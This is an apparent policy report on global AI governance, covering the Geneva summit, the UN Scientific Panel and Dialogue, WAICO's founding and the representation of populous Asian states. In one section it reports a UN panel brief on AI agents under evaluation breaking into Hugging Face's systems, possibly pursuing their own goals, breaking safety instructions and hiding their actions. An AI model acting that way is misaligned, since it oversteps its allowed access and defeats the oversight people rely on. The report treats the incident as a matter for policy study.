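The actual process has been less formal. Switzerland offered to host, and its president, Guy Parmelin, secured Geneva as the venue when he met Indian prime minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The organisers plan some continuity by inviting the earlier hosts, and they want mainly ministers responsible for AI to attend instead of heads of state, as cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als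 Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, thinks this will make the discussions more concrete. These plans do not settle which other countries will be invited.

The Swiss government has chosen two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity "for all" and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. According to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), it hopes for a joint declaration that the Emirates can develop further, and Rösti wants to leave most standards to companies. Members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament want the government to go further, and have asked it to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and seek results that others can verify, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

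The Geneva summit will test the dilution argument. If a group of participants as broad as New Delhi's agrees on severe risks again, the number of participants was not the main obstacle. If a summit with a rich European host also leaves out severe risks, it will be harder to blame the omission on hosting in the Global South.

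## The United Nations bodies and China's new organisation

The host of an AI summit chooses the guests. The UN and China have both tried open membership instead, the UN through a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and China through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The UN Dialogue has drawn far more countries than WAICO, but most of WAICO's founders had not been party to any of the seven older initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted. Neither the UN bodies nor WAICO has any known power to make a company change how it develops AI.

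### How the UN created its panel and dialogue

The UN advisory body's 2024 report proposed seven measures, including an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund for AI. That September the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation in which governments decided to create the panel. On 26 August 2025 they settled its terms in resolution 79/325, which also set up the dialogue. The fund was still a proposal when Guterres raised it again in New Delhi in February 2026.

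Governments adopted the resolution by consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that developing countries must take a full part in shaping AI governance and that the process must respect sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the new bodies would particularly help developing countries build capacity, Xinhua reported.

Despite the consensus, governments had disagreed about how much say they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

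Governments review the drafts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), approve its summaries for policymakers and help to choose the questions it studies. This makes them more likely to accept the findings, but each assessment takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN Scientific Panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text.

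Developing countries therefore lost the feature that would have given every government a formal voice in the panel's work. Their representation depends instead on who the 40 members are, and a member's nationality is a poor guide to which institutions and interests they know best. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments on both sides had wanted to protect the panel from the industry.

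Governments also disagreed about how the panel should run itself, and Oweke says they settled for a vague resolution. The IPCC has a plenary of all member states that sets rules on conflicts of interest and on how experts write reports, but the resolution did not set out a process for writing such rules for the UN Scientific Panel. Governments had also been unwilling to make the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat, preferring a wider group of UN agencies. In practice that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency.

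The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the 117 in favour made up 61% of the membership.

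Ukraine had joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel, but it abstained because it objected to one expert. Russia had nominated the expert, who Ukraine said helped to manage a leading Russian state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so governments could not vote against one person alone.

### The panel's reports and severe risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that governments need evidence to regulate well, but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights and child safety, so severe risk was one subject among many.

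The panel's second publication, a brief released on 21 September 2026, dealt directly with severe risk. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the brief. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

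Yoshua Bengio, the panel's Canadian co-chair, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could occur when an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, is able to pursue that goal, and operates in an environment that allows it to. All three conditions were present in the Hugging Face breach. The panel offered two interpretations. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better cybersecurity would deal with the first problem but might fail against the second, because an agent that understands a safeguard can plan around it.

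The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviewed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and thinks they may not be enough for more capable agents.

This brief is good evidence against the claim that a regionally balanced body will neglect severe risks. Twenty-five of the panel's 40 members come from outside the UN's Western group, and its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, is from the Philippines. Although China's representative urged the panel at the February vote to make capacity building a "core issue", the panel chose loss of control for its first brief.

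However, the members do not speak for governments, and the brief doesn't show what governments would have written. None of the Group of 77's four priorities in Geneva in July concerned catastrophic risk. Many panel members are nationals of countries in that group, so the difference between experts and diplomats probably mattered more than the mix of regions. No UN body has to approve the panel's findings. If governments had won the right to approve the text, they might have asked for a different subject or softer wording.

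The result is also limited in other ways. The breach was a major news story, and any panel on AI might have written about it. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on frontier risks, so his influence may explain the choice of subject better than the panel's composition. Thematic briefs go through less scientific review than annual reports, and the panel issued this one unedited, in time for the General Assembly's high-level week. The annual report due before the next UN Dialogue will be a better test, because members will have to decide how much space to give severe risk alongside six other subjects.

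### The Geneva meeting

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first UN Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue is a forum for discussing policy and building consensus, and it cannot adopt binding rules. EJIL: Talk! describes it as a place where governments can compare and contest the approaches of smaller forums and, where appropriate, make them compatible.

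Its main product so far is a public record of governments' positions. Governments are divided on human rights, but not neatly by region or wealth. Statements by the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. Those by Türkiye, Japan and the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a coalition that China helped to start, did not mention human rights. Japan had backed the Bletchley Declaration, which does mention them, so omitting human rights from one statement is weak evidence that a government rejects the idea.

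Many governments called for some coordination of their rules, but they said little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access to AI technology, together with help for countries to set conditions on that access, is more promising. Many governments raised the subject, which fits the UN's development work. A commitment on access would still need money or computing power, and companies control most of the computing power.

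Some participants doubted that the UN needed new AI bodies yet. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil-society groups active in more than 60 countries, said in Geneva that he felt "a bit uneasy". In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), he argues that governments were still working out how to govern digital technology when they came under pressure to design institutions for AI. He would build on existing processes such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Using existing processes matters most for small delegations, because a ministry with two technology specialists has to take them away from other work each time it sends them to a new forum. But an existing forum's agenda may be hard to change.

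The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. Governments will be able to accept or reject Costa Rica's specific proposals for shared incident reporting and tests in several languages. If they accept neither, a second round of national statements will add little to the first.

### Who founded WAICO

Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside a 13-point plan for global AI governance. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, China's foreign ministry said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. At the time, China had not published a charter.

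A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many of the governments that sent officials had therefore not signed the agreement.

The fullest list of the first 29 signatories is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed*, from the car and technology website Supercar Blondie. It matches an independent count in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), which reported 10 African and 12 Asian signatories and named six others. Supercar Blondie's list has the same numbers and names, plus Nicaragua. Fudan University recorded eight more countries signing at the end of July,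 which brings the identified founders to 37, but China and Russia both give a total of 38.

| UN regional group | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 and 31 July 2026 | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 24% |
| Asia-Pacific | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 28% |
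| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 15% |
| Eastern Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 17% |
| Western Europe and Others | None | None | 0% |

"Congo" could mean either country of that name, and the one whose capital is Kinshasa has more than 100 million people. The 37 founders, excluding Congo, have about 40% of the world's population by a rough calculation from UN estimates, and China accounts for a little over two-fifths of that. Kenya is the only country that helped found both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes.

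Six of the world's ten most populous countries signed: China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and Ethiopia. India, the United States and Nigeria are not among the 37, and Bangladesh chose to be an observer. Egypt, Japan, Mexico and the Philippines, each with more than 100 million people, are also missing. One of these countries could be the unidentified thirty-eighth founder.

### Three predictions, and what happened

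In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues published three predictions about WAICO that can be checked against its founding list. They expected its members to be mainly developing countries that were largely absent from Western-led bodies. They also expected it to set no political or values-based condition for joining, and to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI.

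For the first prediction, the UN advisory body's seven initiatives provide a comparison. Of the 193 UN members, 118 were party to none of the seven in 2024 and 75 were party to at least one. Twenty-eight of WAICO's 37 identified founders come from the first group and nine from the second:

share of the absent countries that joined WAICO = 28 ÷ 118 ≈ 24%

share of the other countries that joined WAICO = 9 ÷ 75 = 12%

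Countries absent from the older forums were therefore about twice as likely to join WAICO, as predicted. The other nine members are Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. None of the 37 members belongs to the OECD. But three-quarters of the countries absent from the older forums did not join WAICO either, so open membership alone was not enough to bring them in.

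The second prediction also fits what is known. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to a "people-centered principle", and mentions no test of a country's political system. The signatories include Brazil and South Africa as well as Belarus and Myanmar. This was an easy prediction, though, because China had already promised to admit any willing government. The ministry's account does not specify whether later applicants need existing members' approval.

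The third prediction holds less strongly. Three of WAICO's 37 members, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belonged to the Global Partnership, which had 28 member countries. If those 28 had been as likely to join WAICO as the UN's other members, about five would have joined (37 × 28 ÷ 193 ≈ 5.4). With such small numbers, the difference between three and five could easily be chance.

Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as the anchor of a second pole in AI governance, built around development. Their predictions also fit a simpler explanation, that governments joined because they wanted good relations with China. In either case, most members would be developing countries and there would be no values test for membership. WAICO's spending would be better evidence, because an organisation built around development should fund training, computing access or shared tools for its poorer members.

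### WAICO's rules and ratification

WAICO's stated aims are broad. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among them in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Klerk.ru also lists helping members to share technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. These aims describe help that WAICO could offer, and none requires a member to pass a law, test a model or report an incident.

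The official Chinese account does not give the voting rules or the budget, but Sytnik's column in Kommersant describes both. When the council cannot reach consensus, it would decide by a two-thirds vote, so any 13 of the 38 members could block a decision. Payments are voluntary, and China, as founder and host, is the most likely large donor. A member that depends on Chinese-funded projects may be reluctant to vote against China, even though it has an equal vote.

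China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founder to approve it. Later that month Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a resolution accepting the agreement, and his country's foreign ministry was to notify China, according to the Russian news site Vesti.ru.

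It is unclear whether the agreement is already in force. A Klerk.ru article first says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but later gives that date for the Russian government's resolution. The second is more plausible, since only China and Russia are known to have completed their approval. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an article in the Italian newspaper La Verità, paraphrases a Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that China would run the organisation's work in the meantime. China may therefore choose the first staff and projects before most other founders have approved the agreement.

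Members have met once, in Beijing. Iranian officials there proposed a department for AI ethics, called for affordable access to computing power and AI models, and asked for action against military uses of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. One of them said that some members had received the ethics proposal well. The meeting let Iran, which had been party to none of the seven older initiatives, raise subjects in a standing AI organisation. This does not show that Iran has influence, which would require other members to adopt one of its proposals.

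### Comparing the UN bodies with WAICO

| | UN Scientific Panel | UN Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Governments that sign and approve the agreement |
| Reach so far | 37 nationalities | Nearly 170 states | 38 signatories, two known approvals |
| Who decides | The experts, with no government approval | Nobody can bind anyone | One vote per member |
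| Staff and money | UN staff, coordinated by the UN's digital technology office | UN agencies | Headquarters in Shanghai, voluntary payments |
| How it could have influence | Evidence that governments trust | Positions that many governments share | Technology, training and joint projects |

The difference in reach does not show that governments prefer the UN, because attending a two-day meeting in Geneva requires little of a government, while signing a treaty commits it to an organisation. Many countries can also do both, and the founders of WAICO are all UN members.

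Supporters of the UN bodies argue that AI crosses borders and that only the UN includes everyone. Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI needs governance "that no State can build by itself". The United States objects that the UN is exceeding its mandate, while Oweke worries that the panel might lose touch with the governments meant to use its work. Closer ties to those governments would address Oweke's concern but make the panel look even more like a regulator to the United States.

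WAICO's supporters stress development. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told his Pakistani counterpart that the organisation would build capacity and prevent an "intelligence divide" between countries, according to 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* (2026). Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Critics cited by Guey and colleagues ask who will fund WAICO, who will make its decisions, and how an organisation open to every state can write effective rules.

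Another objection is that the UN already has a body that works on development and is open to any state. This is the ITU, whose mandate centres on closing the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general organisation for governing AI. This is accurate, but a health ministry that needs training and computers will care more about which body delivers them than about how broad its mandate is. WAICO will be worth joining for such a ministry only if it offers more than the ITU and other agencies already do.

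Guey and colleagues consider three possible roles for WAICO: competing with Western clubs, complementing the UN, or coordinating developing countries that then carry a shared position into larger forums. They think the evidence fits the third best. But the Group of 77 and China already coordinates 134 countries at the UN, including most of WAICO's founders. WAICO would add a headquarters, staff and money for projects, so its practical help is likely to matter more than its role as a caucus.

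Guterres treats WAICO as compatible with the UN. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. His support makes it easier for a government to join without seeming to turn away from the UN. The two could still compete for the attention of small ministries, which may have to choose between a workshop in Shanghai and a meeting in New York.

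### China's work inside the UN

China also promotes capacity building through the UN. In July 2024 it introduced a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The Group of Friends that spoke in Geneva grew out of the same campaign. While preparing WAICO, China asked the UN Scientific Panel to treat capacity building as a core issue. It can thus pursue capacity building through both widely supported UN texts in New York and its own projects in Shanghai.

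This approach appeals to poorer governments, most of which want more capacity whoever proposes it. It also gives China allies in later votes, although nothing in the public record links a country's support at the UN to a particular offer of help. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, so their effect depends on which governments and companies pay for courses and computers.

### The United States and China

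The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, also deal with each other directly. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

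The announcement came four days after the UN Scientific Panel had warned that a local AI failure could spread across borders. A channel between Washington and Beijing could help contain such a failure faster than an annual meeting of 193 states. Countries that would also suffer, such as Indonesia or Kenya, are not part of that channel. They would learn of an incident only if one of the two governments chose to tell them, and neither the UN Dialogue nor WAICO has yet set up a way to notify them.

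## Why populous Asian states are underrepresented

India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines and Vietnam have about 29% of the world's people but held only 9 of the 211 places in the seven initiatives that the UN advisory body examined in 2024. Commentators' explanations include rich countries' membership rules, small ministries, a lack of safety researchers and the governments' own priorities. Membership records best support two explanations. Forums with one seat per state always underrepresent large countries relative to their population, and hosts mostly chose governments they already worked with. Most of the other explanations apply equally to Singapore, Kenya and Rwanda, which have far fewer people but still gained seats.

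### How much of the gap is arithmetic

The six countries' representation ratio in the seven initiatives was very low:

share of places = 9 ÷ 211 ≈ 4.3%

ratio = 4.3 ÷ 29.1 ≈ 0.15

Suppose that all six had joined every initiative except the G7 statement, which was closed to outsiders. They would have held 36 places, and the total would have risen to 238:

ratio with full participation = (36 ÷ 238) ÷ 29.1% ≈ 0.52

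Full participation would therefore have raised the figure from 0.15 to only 0.52, closing less than half of the gap to 1. The rest of the gap exists because each country gets one seat regardless of population, so India has as many seats as Iceland. Entry barriers, staffing and priorities can explain only the part of the gap between 0.15 and 0.52.

The six states are better represented than most countries, without adjusting for population. They belonged to 1.5 of the seven initiatives on average, compared with 1.1 for all UN members. Three of the six have a national on the UN Scientific Panel, compared with 37 of the 193 UN members (19%).

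A large population alone does not guarantee participation. Bangladesh, with 176 million people, was party to none of the seven initiatives, while Rwanda, with about 15 million, was party to two. But populous countries are less likely to be left out completely. Of the 16 countries with more than 100 million people, five (31%) were party to none, compared with 64% of all other countries. Eight of the other 11 belong to the G20, which admits large economies, so the advantage probably comes from economic size.

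### The six governments

| Country | Population, 2025 | Main AI policy body | Safety institute | Part in UN talks, 2026 | Forums joined or texts endorsed, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | Ministry of Electronics and IT | Yes, since January 2025 | A junior foreign minister led its Geneva delegation | Hosted the New Delhi summit, joined Pax Silica |
| Indonesia | 286 million | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | None known | Covered by the Group of 77's statement | Hiroshima Friends Group, New Delhi declaration, WAICO |
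| Pakistan | 255 million | Ministry of IT and Telecommunication | None known | Foreign minister addressed the Security Council | WAICO |
| Bangladesh | 176 million | ICT Division | None known | Its foreign minister presided over the General Assembly | New Delhi declaration, WAICO observer |
| Philippines | 117 million | Shared by several departments | None known | A Filipina co-chairs the scientific panel | New Delhi declaration |
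| Vietnam | 102 million | Ministry of Science and Technology | None known | Covered by the Group of 77's statement | WAICO |

**India** is the clearest exception. It has a safety institute, national governance guidelines and a seat in most forums it has sought to join. The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue held an in-person consultation in New Delhi during the February summit, according to IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In NDTV's *India's Opening*, the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee attributes India's standing to public digital systems that reach hundreds of millions of people. Indian banks, for example, use a tool called MuleHunter.AI to flag accounts that move stolen money. India is underrepresented mostly because each state gets one seat, whatever its population.

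**Indonesia** is a different kind of exception, because it accepts seats from almost everyone, including the G7 and China. As a G20 member and Southeast Asia's largest economy, it is an obvious choice for hosts who want one country from the region. But most of these seats gave it little say, and no Indonesian sits on the UN Scientific Panel.

**Pakistan** was late to join AI forums. Its government approved a national AI policy in 2025, with planned investment of 278 billion rupees (about $1 billion) by 2030 and a training programme for one million people, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan deepens technology ties with China*. The planned investment is roughly $4 per person. Pakistan's elected Security Council seat in 2026 let its foreign minister speak in the council's debate on AI. The Pakistani on the scientific panel, Bilal Mateen, is chief AI officer at the health organisation PATH, according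 to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.

Rotation among the UN's regional groups helped Bangladesh gain the presidency of the General Assembly, which it held in 2026, when The Straits Times reported a surge of interest in AI. No limited-membership AI group had ever given Bangladesh a comparable role, though the Assembly's president doesn't decide the outcome of its debates.

The panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is an influential Philippine national. But she teaches at Columbia University and was a prominent critic of a former Philippine president, so her seat is weak evidence of Manila's influence.

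**Vietnam** was absent from the Bletchley Park summit. In June 2026, India convened a forum where science academies from BRICS countries and partners, including Vietnam, China and Indonesia, worked towards a shared declaration on AI, according to New Kerala's *INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026). Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement a month later.

### Membership rules and invitations

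Of the seven forums, only the G7, which selects for wealth, has an entry requirement that no developing country could meet. Critics usually make a broader complaint, that AI forums select for wealth, OECD ties or declared values.

Income explains little about representation elsewhere. Vietnam's income per person is more than four times Rwanda's, yet Britain invited Rwanda to the Bletchley Park summit and Vietnam did not attend. Income also didn't keep India or Senegal out of the Global Partnership on AI. Countries could adopt the OECD's AI principles without being members, as Egypt and Singapore did. None of the six had done so, and it isn't clear whether they had asked to.

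Declared values don't explain the pattern any better. Bletchley's guests included China, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda, none of them a liberal democracy. The Council of Europe has the most explicit values test, and its treaty talks included none of the six. Of the 11 outside states that helped negotiate, Schwab and colleagues count five from Latin America and describe the rest as high-income OECD countries. But a test of democratic values can't by itself explain why India, Indonesia and the Philippines were missing. Wealth doesn't explain the selection either, since Peru took part.

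Prior contact with the host is the more convincing explanation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to launch a network on the science of AI safety and to invest in their own institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). All of the network's ten founding members except Kenya came from that leaders' session. India, Indonesia and the Philippines were also in Seoul, but they joined only the ministers' statement the next day.

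An early invitation can lead to later seats, as invitations to the Bletchley summit led to seats on the International AI Safety Report's review panel. A government that missed the first meeting can be absent from everything that grew out of it without having been rejected each time.

This explanation is hard to confirm because hosts rarely say why they left a country out. Britain may have chosen Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda to represent Africa, and considered India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore enough to represent South and Southeast Asia.

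### Safety institutes and researchers

The lack of an institute is a reasonable explanation for the absence of five of the six states, since a country without testers has little to offer a testing network. It does not explain India's absence. India's institute was nearly a year old in December 2025, when the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed the same ten members that had founded the network. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the same list. Neither page states conditions for joining, and India may not have applied.

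By contrast, Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes two months after the UN's advisory body left it off a list of places with such institutes.

The number of researchers doesn't explain India's absence either. On Stanford HAI's figures, India has many more AI authors and inventors than Singapore:

India's AI workforce ÷ Singapore's ≈ 50,460 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 8

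Singapore had an institute earlier and used it sooner. Ee and Kraprayoon report that it joined its American and British counterparts in the first pilot of joint testing in November 2024. They also suggest that taking part in such work may encourage countries to develop their own AI. If so, some populous Asian states lack institutes partly because they are underrepresented, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

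The UN Scientific Panel used a looser test. Its 19 women and 21 men had to have globally recognised expertise in AI, and the UN also considered geography and gender (UN News, 2026). Burkina Faso and Uganda each have a member, so a small research base doesn't rule a country out. Indonesia's or Vietnam's absence from the panel is therefore weak evidence that either lacks qualified people.

The absence of the six from the network has a practical cost, because its joint safety test left out most of their main languages.

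### Small diplomatic and technical staffs

Following AI diplomacy in 2026 meant sending people to New Delhi in February, Tokyo in March, Geneva and Shanghai in July, New York in September and Bridgetown in November. Only about half of the Hiroshima Friends Group came to Tokyo, which could equally reflect small staffs or a lack of interest.

Some evidence suggests that money limits who attends. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026) reports that the project supported travel for four dozen academic and civil-society experts, though they were not government delegates. The UN tried to lower the cost by holding consultations online and by region as well as in person (ITU, 2026).

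Bąk and colleagues, writing from the region, describe policymakers who are simply trying to keep pace with foreign AI technology, and say that Asian debates on catastrophic risk have barely advanced. Their account is plausible, but there appears to be no published count of AI specialists in the six foreign ministries or of the people each sent to Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) counts 163 country delegations there, regardless of their size, and more than 60 ministers. Other accounts give slightly more countries.

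Small states weaken the explanation further. El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the Dialogue, though they have fewer than ten million people between them and India's foreign service is far larger than either's. At least at the UN, where the chairs matter more than delegation size, one experienced ambassador with a clear instruction can apparently have more influence than a large ministry.

Staff size probably matters more for a country's influence in negotiations than for whether it has a seat. A minister can sign a summit declaration with little staff support, but proposing an amendment requires someone who has read the earlier drafts and knows which other governments might support the change.

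### Frontier AI and priorities at home

None of the six builds frontier AI, and most cannot afford to. Pakistan's entire AI investment plan to 2030 is about equal to the forecast cost of training one leading model in 2027. Bhattacharjee reports that India is expanding its public computing programme from about 38,000 graphics chips to nearly 60,000. Even if every chip matched an Nvidia H100, the expanded programme would have about 0.35% of the world's AI computing capacity as Stanford HAI estimates it.

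A government in this position might see little point in a forum about frontier models. Schwab and colleagues describe countries that must govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". Schwab and colleagues also say that many governments care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits, such as computing access, skills and tools in local languages, than about its risks.

The six states put growth and jobs first. Pakistan's AI policy includes a skills programme, and India's guidelines promise "AI for All". Singh, the Indian minister, told the Geneva meeting that developing countries could not participate meaningfully until they closed "the glaring capacity gaps", according to Business Standard's *India calls for inclusive, responsible AI governance at UN Global Dialogue*.

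But these priorities didn't keep other countries away. Singapore, Kenya and Rwanda do not build frontier models either. Okolo and Raji report that the theme of the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in April 2025, was economic opportunity for Africa's workforce. Rwanda had already signed the Seoul text on severe risks, as had Indonesia and the Philippines.

If a focus on frontier AI had kept populous states away from earlier summits, the New Delhi summit, which centered on access and development, should have brought them in. Bangladesh endorsed the New Delhi declaration after not endorsing the earlier ones. Pakistan and Vietnam did not, although Pakistan's hostile relations with India may be enough to explain its decision.

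Development priorities better explain which forums these states favour. Pakistan's foreign office said the country joined WAICO to help bridge the global AI divide and promote equitable access, Dunya News reports. The WAICO agreement also aims to keep AI safe, fair and beneficial (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), so joining isn't a rejection of safety.

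### Non-alignment between Washington and Beijing

Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)*, an opinion piece on Southeast Asia, argues that non-aligned governments hold back from AI summits because full engagement would signal support for one bloc. This does not fit the record well, since Indonesia and the Philippines both signed the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit, although the article states that Singapore sent the only Southeast Asian delegation.

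Governments that want good relations with both the United States and China more often join both sides' forums. Indonesia is in the G7's Friends Group and in WAICO. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. India joined the American-led Pax Silica and signed an AI partnership with Washington while chairing BRICS. It also started a joint AI effort for Africa with Italy and Kenya. Bhattacharjee calls this hedging and sees it as a chance for India to mediate between the blocs.

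Ee and Kraprayoon write that Southeast Asian governments balance carefully between the United States and China, and that China frequently targets them with cyber espionage. A government that depends on Chinese trade and worries about Chinese hacking has a practical reason to stay on good terms with both countries.

Closeness to one power is a better explanation for some absences. The Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, is not among WAICO's identified founders. Pakistan, which Dunya News calls China's longtime ally, joined in Shanghai during a visit that also covered trade and the next phase of Chinese investment. Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026) reports that Pakistan expected the visit to bring progress on putting the organisation into effect. Neither case proves that the alliance drove the choice, and the Philippines is also outside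 the American-backed network of safety institutes.

### The lack of an Asia-wide body

Okolo and Raji note that Asia has no continent-wide AI initiative comparable to the African Union's strategy. A continental body can give its members a shared text and sign statements for them as a group. The African Union Commission, for example, signed the Paris statement.

However, the African Union has not won its members more seats in the older forums, where Africa had the highest share of absentees. Africa does better on the UN Scientific Panel, with a ratio of 1.1, but most of its lead over the Asia-Pacific group comes from India and China. Without them, the Asia-Pacific group has seven of the 40 seats and 22.6% of the world's people:

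ratio without India and China = 17.5 ÷ 22.6 ≈ 0.8

Southeast Asia is a second test because it does have a regional body, ASEAN. Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam are all members, yet the number of the seven initiatives each had joined ranged from none to four. ASEAN's members also differ widely in capacity. Singapore scored 84.1 and Cambodia 31.2 on a 2022 index of government readiness for AI that Glimpse from the Globe cites.

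South Asia has less to build on. Its regional association had gone more than a decade without a leaders' summit, largely because of the dispute between India and Pakistan. An Asia-wide organisation would have to hold together India, Pakistan, China and Japan. It might produce a common text, but probably one with little substance. For the next UN Dialogue, Bhattacharjee wants India to form a coalition with Brazil, the African Union and ASEAN partners rather than an Asian bloc.

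### What Singapore, Kenya and Rwanda had in common

The three smaller countries have about 78 million people between them, fewer than Vietnam alone. They also share most of the supposed handicaps:

| Supposed handicap | Singapore | Kenya | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or lower-middle income | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the OECD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI policy centred on growth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
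| Ties to both Washington and Beijing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No continental body | Yes | No | No |

Having a national AI plan does not set Kenya and Rwanda apart either. Okolo and Raji list strategies, plans or draft policies in those two countries and in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam.

Singapore, Kenya and Rwanda each had something specific to offer a host or partner early on, and none of it depended on having a large population. Singapore chaired a session at Bletchley Park, tested models with the American and British institutes, and later led the network's multilingual test. Kenya brought reviewers fluent in Swahili and is one of the United States' closest security partners in Africa. Rwanda offered itself as a venue, working with the World Economic Forum, and its 2025 summit drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries.

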